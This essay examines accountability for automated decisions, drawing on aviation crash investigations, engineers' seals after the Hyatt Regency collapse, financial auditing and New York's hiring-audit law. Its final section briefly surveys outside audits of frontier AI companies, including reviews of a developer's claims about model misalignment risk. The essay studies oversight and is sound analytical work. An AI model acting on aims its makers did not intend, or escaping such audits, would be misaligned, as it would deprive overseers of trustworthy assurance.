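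Families of the victims challenged both agreements, and the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit ruled against them on 31 March in *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026). It held that Boeing's breach had released the government from the 2021 agreement, leaving nothing to challenge. It also held that the department had consulted the families enough about the 2025 agreement, and that the victims' rights law gave the court no power to review whether dropping the case was in the public interest. In *A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights* (2026), published in The Volokh Conspiracy, the families' lawyer complained that the same court had called their challenge premature in 2023 and now called it too late. Chiem (2026), in *737 Max Families Ask Full 5th Circ. To Weigh DOJ-Boeing Deal*, reported in April that the families had asked all the court's judges to reconsider.

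The civil cases have been clearer about the company's responsibility. *Widow of UN worker killed in 2019 Boeing 737 Max crash* (Finn, 2026) reports that Naoise Connolly Ryan heard Boeing admit full responsibility for the Ethiopian crash in a public courtroom for the first time. The jury awarded $29 million (Law360, *Ill. Jury Awards UN Worker's Family $29M For Boeing Crash*). But Boeing had accepted liability for compensation in these cases in 2021, so such trials are mainly about how much it should pay. An admission spares a family from proving fault, but it also removes a reason to examine the company's managers in court.

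What those managers knew is still in dispute. In August 2026, companies belonging to the airline Norwegian asked a judge to order testimony from a former Boeing executive about information shared with top leaders during the MAX's development, according to Law360's *Norwegian Air Affiliates Seek Boeing Exec Depo In 737 Case*. By contrast, soon after each crash, the flight recorders had shown how the stabiliser moved.

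The difference exists partly because regulations require a recorder in the aircraft but not in meetings, and partly because settlements ended inquiries that might have supplied the missing evidence. Responsibility may also have been spread among many people, which is known as the problem of many hands. If an engineer relied on an accepted assumption about how quickly pilots react, and a manager relied on the engineer's assessment, better records might have shown only small faults by each person.

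### Air India flight 171

The June 2025 crash of an Air India Boeing 787 exposed a limit of flight recorders. The plane came down shortly after leaving Ahmedabad, killing 260 people, 19 of them on the ground. According to the preliminary findings summarised in *Air India Final Report Expected To Be Delayed* (Ryan, 2026), both engines' fuel switches moved from "run" to "cutoff" about a second apart. One pilot asked the other about the cutoff, and the other said he had not done it. The switches later moved back, but too late for the engines to recover.

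The data recorder shows that the switches changed position, but not who moved them or whether anyone did. The voice recording contains a denial, which could be true, mistaken or a lie. Even if investigators identified the person, they would still have to find out whether the movement was deliberate.

In 2018 the FAA warned that the locking feature on fuel control switches of this type might disengage, but the inspections were voluntary and Air India had not done them. IANS's *No defect found in fuel control switch of Air India plane* (2026) reported in July that tests had found no abnormality in the locking mechanism, while an examination of the whole thrust control module continued. This physical evidence makes one mechanical explanation less likely but doesn't establish what a pilot did or intended. *Indien* (2026), from the German aviation site aero.de, said on 3 August that there was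 still no final report.

A cockpit camera might have shown who touched the switches, but it would have shown little about why. The NTSB has recommended cameras since 2000, and pilots' unions have opposed them as an invasion of privacy.

### What carries over to AI decisions?

Independent investigators seem the most useful feature of aviation to copy. An agency with the legal power to collect evidence from both the bank and the supplier could study the decorator's refusal without relying on either's account. It would still need the supplier's engineers to interpret the data, as KNKT needed Boeing's, so it would have to check their explanations against the records.

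Protected reporting could also help. A caseworker who noticed that the model often refused self-employed applicants might stay silent for fear of being blamed for refusals they had already confirmed. A confidential reporting system run by someone other than the bank or its regulator would reduce that risk. It should not protect managers who ignored the reports.

Survivable recorders are easier to build for software than for aircraft, because copies kept in several places can replace armour. Lion Air's recorder also shows the value of keeping records of ordinary operations. Investigators used its data from earlier flights to find when the fault began, and records of earlier loan decisions could likewise show when a model changed.

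Unlike a plane crash, a wrongful refusal usually goes unnoticed, so an agency overseeing AI would have to look for harm by sampling decisions and comparing groups of applicants.

Airliners also change slowly. US regulators grounded the MAX for 20 months, and when it returned, airlines could apply the lessons to the same basic design. A supplier might replace an AI model several times in that period. Boeing and Airbus build most large airliners, so a regulator can know both companies well, whereas thousands of businesses adapt and deploy AI models.

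Tracing requirements to code is also difficult to transfer to neural networks. A developer can link a line of conventional code to a written requirement, but cannot do the same for an individual weight in a network. Europe's aviation regulator, EASA, has proposed "learning assurance", which relies more on evidence about the training data, the training process and the finished model's performance. That evidence could show that the supplier had tested the model on self-employed applicants, even if nobody could trace a low score to a particular weight.

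In *The Case for an Ethical Black Box* (2017), Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed fitting every robot or autonomous system with the equivalent of a flight recorder. It would continuously record what the system's sensors detected, what the system did and, where possible, the internal states behind its decisions. With colleagues, they later staged mock robot accidents in which volunteers played witnesses and investigators, and in 2022 they published a draft open standard for these recorders in social robots. Winfield also led the development of IEEE 7001, a voluntary transparency standard from 2021 that covers the needs of accident investigators.

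The ethical black box is still mostly a research tool, although carmakers now fit their own recorders. It would be more useful for investigating a care robot that knocks someone over than a loan refusal, where the important events happen in several organisations over many months. In the MAX case, such a recorder could have added detail about why MCAS activated, but the evidence about what Boeing told the FAA came from emails and chat messages that the company happened to have kept.

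## How does an engineer's signature make someone answerable for a structure?

After the 737 MAX crashes, investigators and lawyers had to search Boeing's messages to learn who had known about the changes to MCAS. American building law is meant to settle part of that question before construction begins, by having a licensed engineer put a personal seal on the drawings. A state board can take away the engineer's licence if the engineer did the job badly.

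### The engineer of record

The engineer of record is the licensed person who seals a project's design and takes responsibility for it. The seal shows the engineer's name and licence number. Missouri's statute *Personal seal, how used, effect of* (2005) makes engineers personally responsible for the contents of every document they seal.

Engineers may seal only work done under their "responsible charge". Maryland law, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, defines this as "direct control and personal supervision" of engineering that requires independent judgment. North Carolina's more specific rule, summarised in NCDOT's *Ethics Program 2026* (2026), says the engineer must know the project's scope and limits, and be able to change or reject the work while it is in progress and answer questions about the decisions made.

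These requirements closely resemble the control and knowledge conditions for moral responsibility. Philosophers usually ask after a harm whether anyone met those conditions, whereas the rule forbids engineers to sign until they meet its requirements. The caseworker who spent nine seconds on the decorator's application would meet almost none of them.

A seal also has to be genuine. In a notice to licensees, the Maryland Board for Professional Engineers describes how someone misused three engineers' seals on work sold through a freelance platform. The board traced the culprit to Bangladesh. It recommends digital signatures, which show who signed a document and whether anyone has changed it since.

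### The Hyatt Regency walkways

On 17 July 1981, two walkways fell into the crowded lobby of the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City, killing 114 people. The hotel had been open for about a year.

The second-floor walkway had hung directly below the fourth-floor one. Steel rods passed through hollow beams under each walkway, and each beam rested on a nut and washer on the rod. The original drawings showed continuous rods running from the roof through the upper walkway to the lower one, so each walkway would rest on its own nuts and the upper walkway would not carry the lower one's weight.

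The steel fabricator, Havens Steel, had trouble making this arrangement and proposed two sets of shorter rods, one to hang the upper walkway from the roof and the other to hang the lower walkway from the upper one. The rods from the roof would carry the same weight as before, but the upper walkway's connections to them would have to support both walkways.

For design purposes, a typical span of walkway weighed about 16,500 pounds and had to carry a crowd weighing 24,100 pounds, for a total of 40,600 pounds. Two rods shared that load, so each connection between beam and rod had to carry about 20,300 pounds, or 20.3 kips (a kip is 1,000 pounds of force). With the shorter rods, each upper connection also had to carry the lower walkway's 20.3 kips, which doubled its load. A connection must also be stronger than its expected load, here by a safety factor of at least 1.67.

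The federal investigators built copies of the connections, loaded them until they failed, and tested pieces of the wreckage. The table gives the results from the National Bureau of Standards' *Investigation of the Kansas City Hyatt Regency Walkways Collapse* (1982), in kips per upper connection.

| | One continuous rod | Two rods, as built |
|---|---|---|
| Design load | 20.3 | 40.7 |
| Strength expected under the code | 33.9 | 68 |
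| Estimated actual strength | 20.5 | 18.6 |
| Actual strength as a share of expected | 60% | 27% |

The walkways could barely support their own weight. That weight put 18.9 kips on the most heavily loaded connection, slightly more than its estimated strength of 18.2 kips. The people on the walkways added at most 2.5 kips. If one connection failed, the others could not take over its load.

The original design was also illegal, but it would probably have survived that evening, because no connection would have carried more than about 11.5 kips. A connection that met the code for the original design would probably have survived the change of rods too, because it would have had to be able to hold 33.9 kips, well above the 21.4 kips on the most heavily loaded connection. The collapse therefore required both the mistake that left the connections weak and the one that doubled their load.

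### Who approved the second rod?

Jack Gillum, president of the structural engineering firm, G.C.E. International, put his seal on the structural drawings, and Daniel Duncan, the project engineer, ran the work. According to the Missouri Court of Appeals in *Duncan v. Missouri Board for Architects, Professional Engineers & Land Surveyors* (1988), Duncan testified that he had expected the fabricator, Havens, to design the connections. Engineers often left this to fabricators, but Duncan's drawings did not assign the task to Havens. They omitted loads that Havens would have needed and looked like a finished design, and Havens read them as one.

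Havens then produced shop drawings, which show how a fabricator will make and join each piece. A G.C.E. technician noticed the change from one rod to two and asked Duncan about it. Duncan answered that it was "basically the same as the one rod concept". He did not check the upper connection or sketch how its parts fitted together, although the firm's procedures called for a detailed check. The contractor, the engineers and the architect all stamped the drawings as reviewed, but none of them had done calculations for the connection.

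The conversations about the change were harder to establish. Havens said it had telephoned G.C.E. for approval, and G.C.E. denied receiving the call. An architect testified that Duncan had assured him the new arrangement was safe, while the engineers maintained that the two had discussed only how it would look. The court believed the architect, finding it hard to see why anyone would consult a structural engineer about appearance alone. The approved shop drawings showed two rods, so the case against the engineers did not depend on anyone's memory of a phone call.

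A missing record also counted against them. Duncan testified that he had calculated whether the beam's thin steel sides could bear the new load, but G.C.E.'s files contained no such calculation, which the firm would normally have kept. The court thought it reasonable to infer from the evidence that he had not done the necessary work. The missing calculation would prove very little if the firm kept poor records.

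The engineers had another chance to find the fault when part of the atrium roof collapsed during construction and the owner paid G.C.E. extra to check the design of the whole atrium. Gillum promised to look personally at every connection in the hotel. The firm reported that the walkways were satisfactory, but it had checked only the roof steel.

### What the court decided

The state board revoked both engineers' licences and the firm's certificate after a commission heard 27 days of evidence and wrote a 442-page decision. The engineers appealed and lost on almost every point.

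Their main defence was that the profession customarily relied on fabricators to design connections. The court replied that custom cannot override a statute. An engineer may let someone else design a connection but remains responsible for it, a duty the court called "non-delegable". It noted that Missouri's licensing law exempted people who worked for manufacturers, including steel fabricators. If engineers could pass responsibility to a fabricator, the people responsible might be ones the board could not discipline.

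In his defence, Gillum testified that he did not control Havens's employees and so could not accept responsibility for their drawings. Andreas Matthias makes much the same argument about learning machines. It fails in Gillum's case because his firm could have rejected the shop drawings, and the law let him disclaim particular documents in a signed and sealed statement. He did neither, so his seal covered the whole engineering project.

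The court upheld discipline against Gillum for Duncan's failures as well as his own, which included sealing the drawing without making sure anyone had reviewed it. It justified this on the grounds that licensing is meant to protect the public rather than to punish. That reasoning supports taking away a licence, but it does not show that Gillum deserved moral blame for everything Duncan did.

The board also did not have to prove that the engineers caused the collapse. They had breached their duty by the time their design was built with their approval, and the board could have disciplined them even if the walkways had never fallen. It did have to prove gross negligence, which the commission defined as "conscious indifference to a professional duty", so an honest mistake in a calculation would not have been enough.

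### England's golden thread

An engineer's seal identifies a person but preserves little of the reasoning behind a design. After the Grenfell Tower fire killed 72 people in London in 2017, England took almost the opposite approach. The Building Safety Act 2022 requires a "golden thread", a digital record of safety information. RICS, the surveyors' professional body, describes this record as following a building from planning to handover and beyond.

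The duty applies to higher-risk buildings, mainly blocks of flats at least 18 metres or seven storeys high. During design and construction, the client, the principal designer and the principal contractor jointly keep the record. They must log each departure from the approved plans, the reason for it and the people they consulted. Under this duty, the Hyatt's designers and builders would have had to explain in writing why using two rods instead of one was just as safe.

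Once people live in the building, the duty passes to the "accountable persons", who own the common parts or must repair them. They keep plans, assessments of fire and structural risk, maintenance records and a report in which they argue that they are managing those risks. When the regulator tells them to, they must apply for a building assessment certificate. CHAS's *Guide to the Building Safety Act* (2026) lists a functioning golden thread among what they must demonstrate.

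The Building Safety Regulator has refused most of the applications for building assessment certificates that it has decided so far. Al-Khatib's *The BSR Has Refused 31 of 37 Decided RTM Building Assessment Certificate Applications* reports figures the regulator released in May 2026. With 13,699 buildings registered, the regulator had decided 1,012 applications and refused 658 of them, or 65%. It refused 78 of the 96 from companies run by residents. Al-Khatib sells compliance software, but the figures are the regulator's own.

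Nobody can tell from these figures how many refusals were due to bad records, because the regulator does not track its reasons across cases. The regulator had not yet told 11,717 of the buildings to apply, so the refusal rate may not be typical of those buildings. It also has no record of which buildings an outside managing agent runs. The register therefore names the party with the legal duty, often a company, but does not show who does the work.

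In GS1 UK's *Only one in five construction professionals prepared for Building Safety Act requirements* (2026), 90% of 317 respondents had heard of the golden thread, but only 14% said they fully understood it. GS1 sells data standards for products, so it has an interest in finding a problem. More worryingly, 84% reported product substitutions on site. This matters because the Hyatt's second set of rods also began as a change that made construction easier.

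The regulator's next check is at completion. Inside Housing's *How building safety managers can navigate Gateway 3 smoothly* reports that the first new buildings are approaching this final approval, which will depend heavily on the builders' record-keeping.

### Can an engineer seal what an AI designed?

Licensing boards have mostly said that the existing rules still apply when engineers use AI. In 2025, NCEES, the organisation of American licensing boards, adopted the position that licensed professionals keep "ultimate responsibility" and must check AI outputs independently. Idaho's board sent this position to licensees in *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying* (2026), noting a nationwide increase in plans and analyses generated with AI. The position is not law in Idaho. In Canada, Alberta's regulator, APEGA, likewise says in *Guidance for Registrants Regarding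 the Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2025) that registrants' ethical and professional obligations still apply.

North Carolina's board goes further in its *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying Services* (2025), which say engineers who use AI must be able to reproduce the output without any AI program. Engineers should also use only data they have verified, and keep records of inputs, outputs and checks to support a claim of responsible charge.

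The first of these rules is demanding and probably good for conventional structures. If an AI program proposes a connection, the engineer can calculate the load and the strength with ordinary methods, as the federal investigators did for the Hyatt. But an engineer could not seal a design that only an AI program could analyse, so AI may save engineers time but cannot take them beyond what they already understand.

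It is less certain that engineers will do the checking. An engineer who receives forty plausible AI-generated drawings a day is as prone to automation bias as any other reviewer. The boards' guidance makes engineers responsible but does not limit how much they may seal.

*Seven Questions On AI* (2024), by the engineering firm SGH and the law firm Donovan Hatem, expects software suppliers' terms of use to disclaim all liability for what the software produces. The engineer of record would then answer for a tool whose makers, like Havens's staff, are outside the licensing system.

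### Could anyone seal a trained model?

An independent checker of the Hyatt's connections needed three numbers: the load, the strength and the required margin. A credit model has no exact equivalent of any of them, so if the law required someone to seal model 4.2 before the decorator's bank could use it, that person could not check it in the same way.

The building code set the load that the walkways had to be designed to carry, so designers did not have to estimate how many people would use them. That load was about 19 times the weight of the 63 people who were on the two walkways when they fell. No comparable code specifies how many applicants with irregular earnings a credit-scoring supplier must include in its tests, or how severe a recession it must allow for.

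Strength is harder still, and its nearest equivalent is an error rate, which a checker can measure on cases the supplier has never seen. To be 95% confident that the model wrongly refuses fewer than 1% of creditworthy self-employed applicants, the checker would need to test it on 299 such applicants and find no wrong refusals. The checker must also know who was creditworthy. Banks usually learn that only about people they lent to, so the data largely exclude applicants whom earlier models refused.

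Physical structures also behave more predictably than models under untested conditions. A connection that holds 68 kips in a test will also hold 30, but a model that scores one decorator correctly in a test may misjudge another whose income differs by a few pounds.

Structural engineers often compare a complicated computer analysis with a rough hand calculation and investigate if the two are far apart. A checker could still do something similar by scoring the same applicants with a short, readable formula and examining every large disagreement with the model. This would probably have exposed the low scores for irregular earnings, though it would miss any mistake that the formula shared with the model.

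So someone could honestly seal a narrower statement, for example that on a given date, under named settings, model 4.2 met stated error limits for a described group of applicants. The seal would lapse if the bank changed the settings or its customers changed. It would commit the signer to much less than an engineer's seal on a walkway does, but to far more than a manager's click on "approve".

### Who would hold the licence?

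The supplier's lead engineer knows the training data but does not control the pass mark. The bank's executive controls how the bank uses the model but cannot see how the supplier built it. If each signed for their own part, they could repeat the Hyatt mistake, in which the engineer and the fabricator each thought the other had designed the connection.

A standard clause quoted in *Design Delegation*, a paper on the Associated General Contractors' website, covers construction contracts that make a builder responsible for designing part of a project. The owner must specify the performance required, and a licensed professional working for the builder must seal that part of the design. The owner's side remains responsible for whether the requirement was adequate. In the loan case, the bank would have to state in writing how accurate the model must be for self-employed applicants, and would be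 responsible if it left that requirement out.

Another option is to license the software. BOC's *AI and Healthcare Regulation in 2026* (2026), a presentation from the body that certifies athletic trainers, describes Doctronic, an AI service that renews existing prescriptions under an agreement with the state of Utah. Doctors review the renewals in its first phase, and the state's licensing board has urged Utah to shut it down. Regulators can limit what a product is permitted to do and withdraw permission if it performs badly. But losing a licence deters engineers because they have careers to protect. Software has no career, so a person or company would still have to answer for a licensed product.

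### Should AI engineers need a licence?

The best argument for licensing is that it gives an employee a reason and a means to refuse. If the bank could not use model 4.2 without an engineer's seal, an engineer who had seen no test on self-employed applicants could refuse to seal it, and managers would have to find another licensed person willing to take the risk. Licensing also makes individuals answerable when a settlement penalizes only their company. A licensing board could discipline an engineer for a reckless approval before anyone proved that it had harmed a particular applicant, as Missouri's board could have done over the Hyatt drawings.

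But licensing depends on agreement about what a competent engineer does. The case against Duncan was strong largely because the building code and the strength of steel were not in dispute. A board judging the supplier's engineers would have no comparable code, so it might punish engineers for bad luck or defer to what large companies usually do. The Association for Computing Machinery opposed licensing software engineers in 1999 partly because it thought the field was not ready. NCEES later offered a licensing exam in software engineering, but dropped it in 2019 after only 81 people had taken it.

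Few people took that exam, mainly because hardly any employer required the licence. Missouri's exemption for manufacturers' employees is typical of American states, and most AI developers also work for companies that make products. A licensing law that kept the exemption would not cover most of the people it was meant for.

A company could also hire a licensed engineer to seal dozens of models a month and take the blame for them, without giving the engineer real power over the training. The requirement of responsible charge is supposed to prevent this, but a licensing board would usually discover the arrangement only after a complaint.

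Licensing everyone who trains a model therefore seems premature and would burden many people whose work poses little risk. It is easier to defend a requirement that applies only to the person who approves a system for decisions such as credit or medical treatment, starting with uses for which regulators have set minimum tests. At the decorator's bank, that person would be the executive, who would have had to ask before signing how the model treated self-employed applicants.

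## What can financial auditing teach about checking automated decisions?

An engineer who seals a drawing vouches for work done under their own control. With company accounts, an outside firm also checks what the managers have signed. The decorator's bank has its accounts audited this way every year. If the bank had made the £12,000 loan, its auditors might have examined it. But a refused loan never reaches the balance sheet, so they have no reason to examine the refusal.

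### How an audit works

Accounts contain claims that auditors call assertions. If the bank reports £80 million of loans to customers, it asserts that the loans exist, that the bank owns them, that the list is complete and that the total allows for borrowers who will not repay. Each assertion needs its own evidence. To test whether loans exist, an auditor picks entries from the accounts and looks for the borrowers. This test cannot reveal a loan missing from the accounts, so to test completeness the auditor starts from signed agreements and checks that each one was entered.

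Auditors trust evidence more if it comes straight from someone outside the company. A bank's auditor, for example, might write to borrowers and ask them to confirm their balances by replying to the audit firm, not the bank.

Nobody can check every loan, so a common method is to treat the £80 million as 80 million separate pounds, draw some at random and examine the loan each one belongs to. A £50,000 loan is then ten times as likely to be selected as a £5,000 one. If £2 million of the loans (2.5% by value) are fictitious, drawing 119 pounds gives a 95% chance of selecting at least one fictitious loan, by the same arithmetic as for random replays.

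The £2 million is the auditor's threshold of materiality, the size at which an error could affect the decisions of people who rely on the accounts. Auditors often start from about 5% of pre-tax profit, which gives £2 million for a bank that earns £40 million. This threshold suits shareholders, but the bank could wrongly refuse hundreds of decorators without coming near it. An audit on behalf of applicants would need separate thresholds for separate groups. If self-employed people are 4% of creditworthy applicants and the bank wrongly refuses half of them, that adds only two percentage points to its overall rate of wrongful refusals.

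Auditors also test internal controls, the procedures meant to prevent errors or catch them early, such as a rule that one employee approves a loan and another releases the money. The auditor checks whether the control would work if people followed it, and then whether they did. If the controls are sound, the auditor can examine fewer loans. The caseworker's review is a control, but it would not work even if followed, because caseworkers are not allowed to approve anyone below the pass mark.

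At the end of an audit, the auditor gives an opinion on whether the accounts are fair in all material respects. A clean opinion offers "reasonable assurance", which is less than a guarantee. The auditor can also object to part of the accounts, reject them altogether, or decline to give an opinion for lack of evidence. AI auditors should also decline when they lack evidence. If a supplier will not show them its training data, it is more honest to report that they could not tell whether there were problems than to report that they found none.

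### The experienced-auditor test

Auditors must document their own work. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) regulates the auditors of listed companies, and its standard *AS 1215* specifies what they must record. An experienced auditor with no previous connection to the audit must be able to understand from the file what the team did, when, how thoroughly, what evidence it obtained and what it concluded. The file must also show who did the work, when they finished, who reviewed it and when. It need not make sense to everyone, because an "experienced" auditor is one who understands auditing and has studied the company's industry.

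Several rules make it harder to change the file later to make the audit look better. Auditors must keep evidence that contradicts their conclusions, and team members who disagree with a conclusion should record their disagreement. If the team checked every 40th invoice, the file must show which invoice they started with. After the file closes, nobody may delete anything, and each addition needs a date, a name and a reason. Auditors keep the file for seven years. The board cut the time they have to assemble the file after issuing their report from 45 days to 14, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2024).

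The standard covers auditors' own files, not their clients' records, but its test is easy to apply to the loan. The outsider might be an experienced credit officer from another bank.

| What the outsider must be able to see | What the decorator's file contains | Does it pass? |
|---|---|---|
| What the reviewer checked, and the result | A click on "confirm" after nine seconds, with no documents open | No |
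| Who did the work, and when | The caseworker's own login and the time | Yes |
| Who reviewed that work, and when | Nothing | No |
| Evidence against the conclusion | The applicant's statements, but no sign that anyone weighed them | Partly |
| The basis for the pass mark | The April minute and the report on defaults | Yes, if the minute gives reasons |

The bank's software would probably count the click as a completed review. Auditors once recorded their work in a similar way, by initialling each step on a checklist, but the PCAOB says in its background notes that initialled steps need supporting documents. The caseworker also could not make up for gaps in the file by insisting months later that they had thought hard about the case, because under the standard a spoken explanation can clarify written evidence but is not enough by itself.

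People can still fake a file. In 2022 KPMG had to pay £14.4 million in Britain because its staff had misled inspectors, partly by writing minutes during an inspection and passing them off as older. Timestamps from an outside party would have exposed the false dates.

### Enron and the executive's signature

The energy company Enron went bankrupt in December 2001, after using partnerships run by its finance chief to hide debts and inflate profits. Its auditor was Arthur Andersen, then one of the world's five largest accounting firms. In 2000, Andersen earned about $25 million from auditing Enron and $27 million from other work for it. When the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American markets, began asking questions in October 2001, Andersen's staff shredded Enron papers and deleted emails until a subpoena arrived in November.

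Andersen argued that its staff had followed an ordinary policy on which documents to keep, but a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice in June 2002, and it gave up auditing public companies. By the time the Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction in 2005, the firm had lost nearly all its employees. The Court overturned it because the judge had not told jurors they could convict only if Andersen knew it was doing wrong.

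The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in July 2002, created the PCAOB and requires a listed company's chief executive and finance chief to personally certify every quarterly and annual report. They must state that they have read the report, that to their knowledge it contains no material falsehood, and that they are responsible for the company's internal controls and have recently evaluated them. They must also state that they have told the auditors about any fraud by managers. An executive who wilfully certifies a report knowing that it breaks the rules faces up to 20 years in prison.

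Each year management must also publish its own assessment of the controls over financial reporting, and at larger companies the auditor gives a separate opinion on them. Destroying or falsifying records to obstruct a federal investigation carries up to 20 years in prison, even if the investigation has not yet begun. This closed a gap in the law used against Andersen, which did not cover people who shredded their own documents. Prosecutors had therefore charged the firm with persuading its staff to destroy documents.

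An executive who signs a statement about the accounts claims to have checked them, which makes ignorance a worse excuse, even though signing does not give the executive any knowledge. Many executives respond by asking their subordinates to sign similar statements about their own departments. This can usefully link the accounts to the people who know the facts, or it can simply shift blame to the subordinates.

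An early prosecution showed the limits of having executives certify accounts. All five former finance chiefs of HealthSouth, a hospital company, pleaded guilty over a huge accounting fraud. The chief executive, Richard Scrushy, had certified the accounts, but prosecutors still had to prove what he knew. He said the finance chiefs had hidden the fraud from him, and a jury acquitted him in 2005.

### Who pays the auditor?

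Andersen's fees illustrate the best-known weakness of auditing: companies pay the firms that check them. Sarbanes-Oxley bans auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit. It also requires a committee of independent directors to hire the auditor, and a new lead partner to take over the audit after five years. But the company still pays, and an auditor who raises too many objections may lose the client.

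Wirecard, a German payments company, collapsed in June 2020 after admitting that €1.9 billion it claimed to hold in the Philippines probably did not exist. Its auditor, EY, had given its accounts clean opinions for about a decade. The Financial Times reported that for at least three years EY had not asked a Singapore bank directly about large sums the bank supposedly held for Wirecard, and had relied on documents from a trustee and Wirecard. In 2023 Germany's audit regulator fined EY €500,000 and barred it for two years from taking on new audits of listed companies and similar clients.

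EY made the fairly simple mistake of relying on evidence that the cash existed from people who had a reason to lie about it. An AI auditor who tests a model only on cases the supplier selected is in much the same position.

### Can auditing become a ritual?

The accounting scholar Michael Power argued in *The Audit Society* (1997) that auditing had spread from company accounts to hospitals, universities and much of government without good evidence that it worked. Auditors usually cannot judge the work itself, for example whether students learned from a lecture, so they check the organisation's quality-control system instead, and the organisation produces whatever paperwork that system needs. People tend to demand more auditing when an audit misses a scandal.

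On this view, auditing changes what it checks. Verma and colleagues quote Power's description of it as "an active process of making things auditable". Suppose an auditor complains that the bank's files contain no reasons for refusals. The bank adds a compulsory box for reasons, and within a month caseworkers are pasting "income insufficiently stable" into it every time. The next audit finds a reason in every file, although caseworkers are examining applications no more carefully than before.

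Heilbrunn (2026), in *Algorithmic governance and the diffusion of responsibility*, makes a more sweeping version of the argument about AI. He imagines a credit officer who acts on a score that neither the officer nor the branch manager can explain. The data scientists understand the model's design but not every prediction, and the executives who approved the model do not fully understand it. Heilbrunn borrows the philosopher Günther Anders's term "Promethean gap" for this difference between what people can produce and what they can understand. He draws on Hannah Arendt to argue that organisations fill the gap with procedures, and that managers stop asking whether a decision is right and instead ask whether staff followed the process.

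He concludes that "traceability expands while accountability shrinks". Everyone involved can explain their own part, but nobody can answer for the whole decision, so organisations should protect room for human judgement and not rely on better records.

The first half of this is plausible, and the evidence on automation bias supports it. But Heilbrunn's unrefereed discussion paper offers illustrations and no measurements, so it cannot show that accountability has shrunk, or that traceability is the reason. In the loan case, the records let us trace the decision from the caseworker to the risk committee. Heilbrunn also asks a lot if the accountable person must understand the whole process. A hospital director can answer for a decision to buy a scanner without knowing much physics, if they asked competent people the right questions.

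### Did the checks improve anything?

A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat offers a partial reply to Power's criticism, because it suggests that audits can change more than paperwork, depending on who pays the auditors. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, studied 473 industrial plants that had to hire auditors to measure their pollution. Under the normal system, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulates, but the true figure was 59%. For about half the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. Those auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and the plants polluted less.

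The results for Sarbanes-Oxley are more mixed. Peter Iliev (2010) compared small companies above and below the size at which reports on internal control became mandatory. The reports led companies to state their earnings more cautiously, but the expense lowered the companies' market value. Daniel Cohen, Aiyesha Dey and Thomas Lys (2008) found that after 2002 companies manipulated their earnings less through accounting estimates and more through real business decisions, such as cutting research spending to reach a profit target. Auditors can challenge an unreasonable estimate but not a legal decision to spend less.

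There is less evidence that executives' signatures help. In the summer of 2002 the SEC ordered the heads of more than 900 large companies to swear that their accounts were accurate. Utpal Bhattacharya, Peter Groznik and Bruce Haslem (2007) found that share prices did not clearly react to whether they did. That shows investors learned little from the signatures, though executives may still have checked their accounts more carefully before signing.

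Audits also miss a lot. Andersen's former clients had to find new auditors in 2002, when their accounts were under close scrutiny. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales (2023) used the frauds that surfaced then to estimate that only about a third of corporate frauds normally come to light.

This is a reasonable but incomplete reply to Power. Auditing works better when the auditor is independent of the client and someone checks the auditor. Even then, some bad behaviour shifts to areas the audit does not cover.

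### New York City's hiring audits

Since July 2023, New York City has enforced one of the first laws to require audits of automated decisions. The law, Local Law 144, covers software that scores or ranks candidates for jobs and promotions. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool in advance.

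The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of them by dividing the group's selection rate by that of the group with the highest rate. If a tool selects 40 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.75. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can use a tool with very low ratios and still comply, as long as it publishes them. The ratio also doesn't measure whether the tool picks people who can do the job.

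For *Null Compliance*, Lucas Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators check the websites of 391 employers. Eighteen employers had posted an audit and 13 had posted a notice to candidates. The researchers could not tell how many of the others were breaking the law. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including human ones. Employers decide for themselves whether they meet any of these conditions, so an employer could avoid the audit by saying that a human reviewer makes up their own mind, even if the reviewer nearly always agrees with the software.

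In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller reported on the city's enforcement. The city agency in charge had received only two complaints in two years. Complaints are a poor basis for enforcement here, because rejected candidates rarely know that software scored them. Three-quarters of the test calls that the Comptroller's auditors made to the city's helpline also went to the wrong place. The agency had checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

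### Auditing the companies that build AI

Companies that develop the most advanced AI models are harder to audit, because the claims to be checked are about what a model might do in future. In January 2026 Miles Brundage and colleagues proposed four "AI Assurance Levels" in *Frontier AI Auditing*. They range from a time-limited audit of particular systems to continuous checking designed to work even if the company tries to deceive the auditors. Accountants already make a simpler distinction between a full audit and a lighter review of quarterly figures. Readers would know from the level how much an auditor could have missed, but a company could also advertise a low level to people who do not know what it means.

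Much of the outside checking so far has come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of AI agents used inside AI companies.

In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. The argument relied partly on a small survey of how people used the model, and METR found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". Financial auditors are similarly wary of treating a borrower's silence as agreement with the stated loan balance. METR said it would probably have rejected the conclusion on the evidence in Anthropic's report alone, but it accepted the conclusion because of later evidence, including its own tests.

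Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes its case on misalignment (AI systems acting on aims their makers did not intend) in a series of numbered claims, including that the expected harm from known misalignment is low. These claims are roughly equivalent to an accountant's assertions. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's verdict in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm had been low as of July, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

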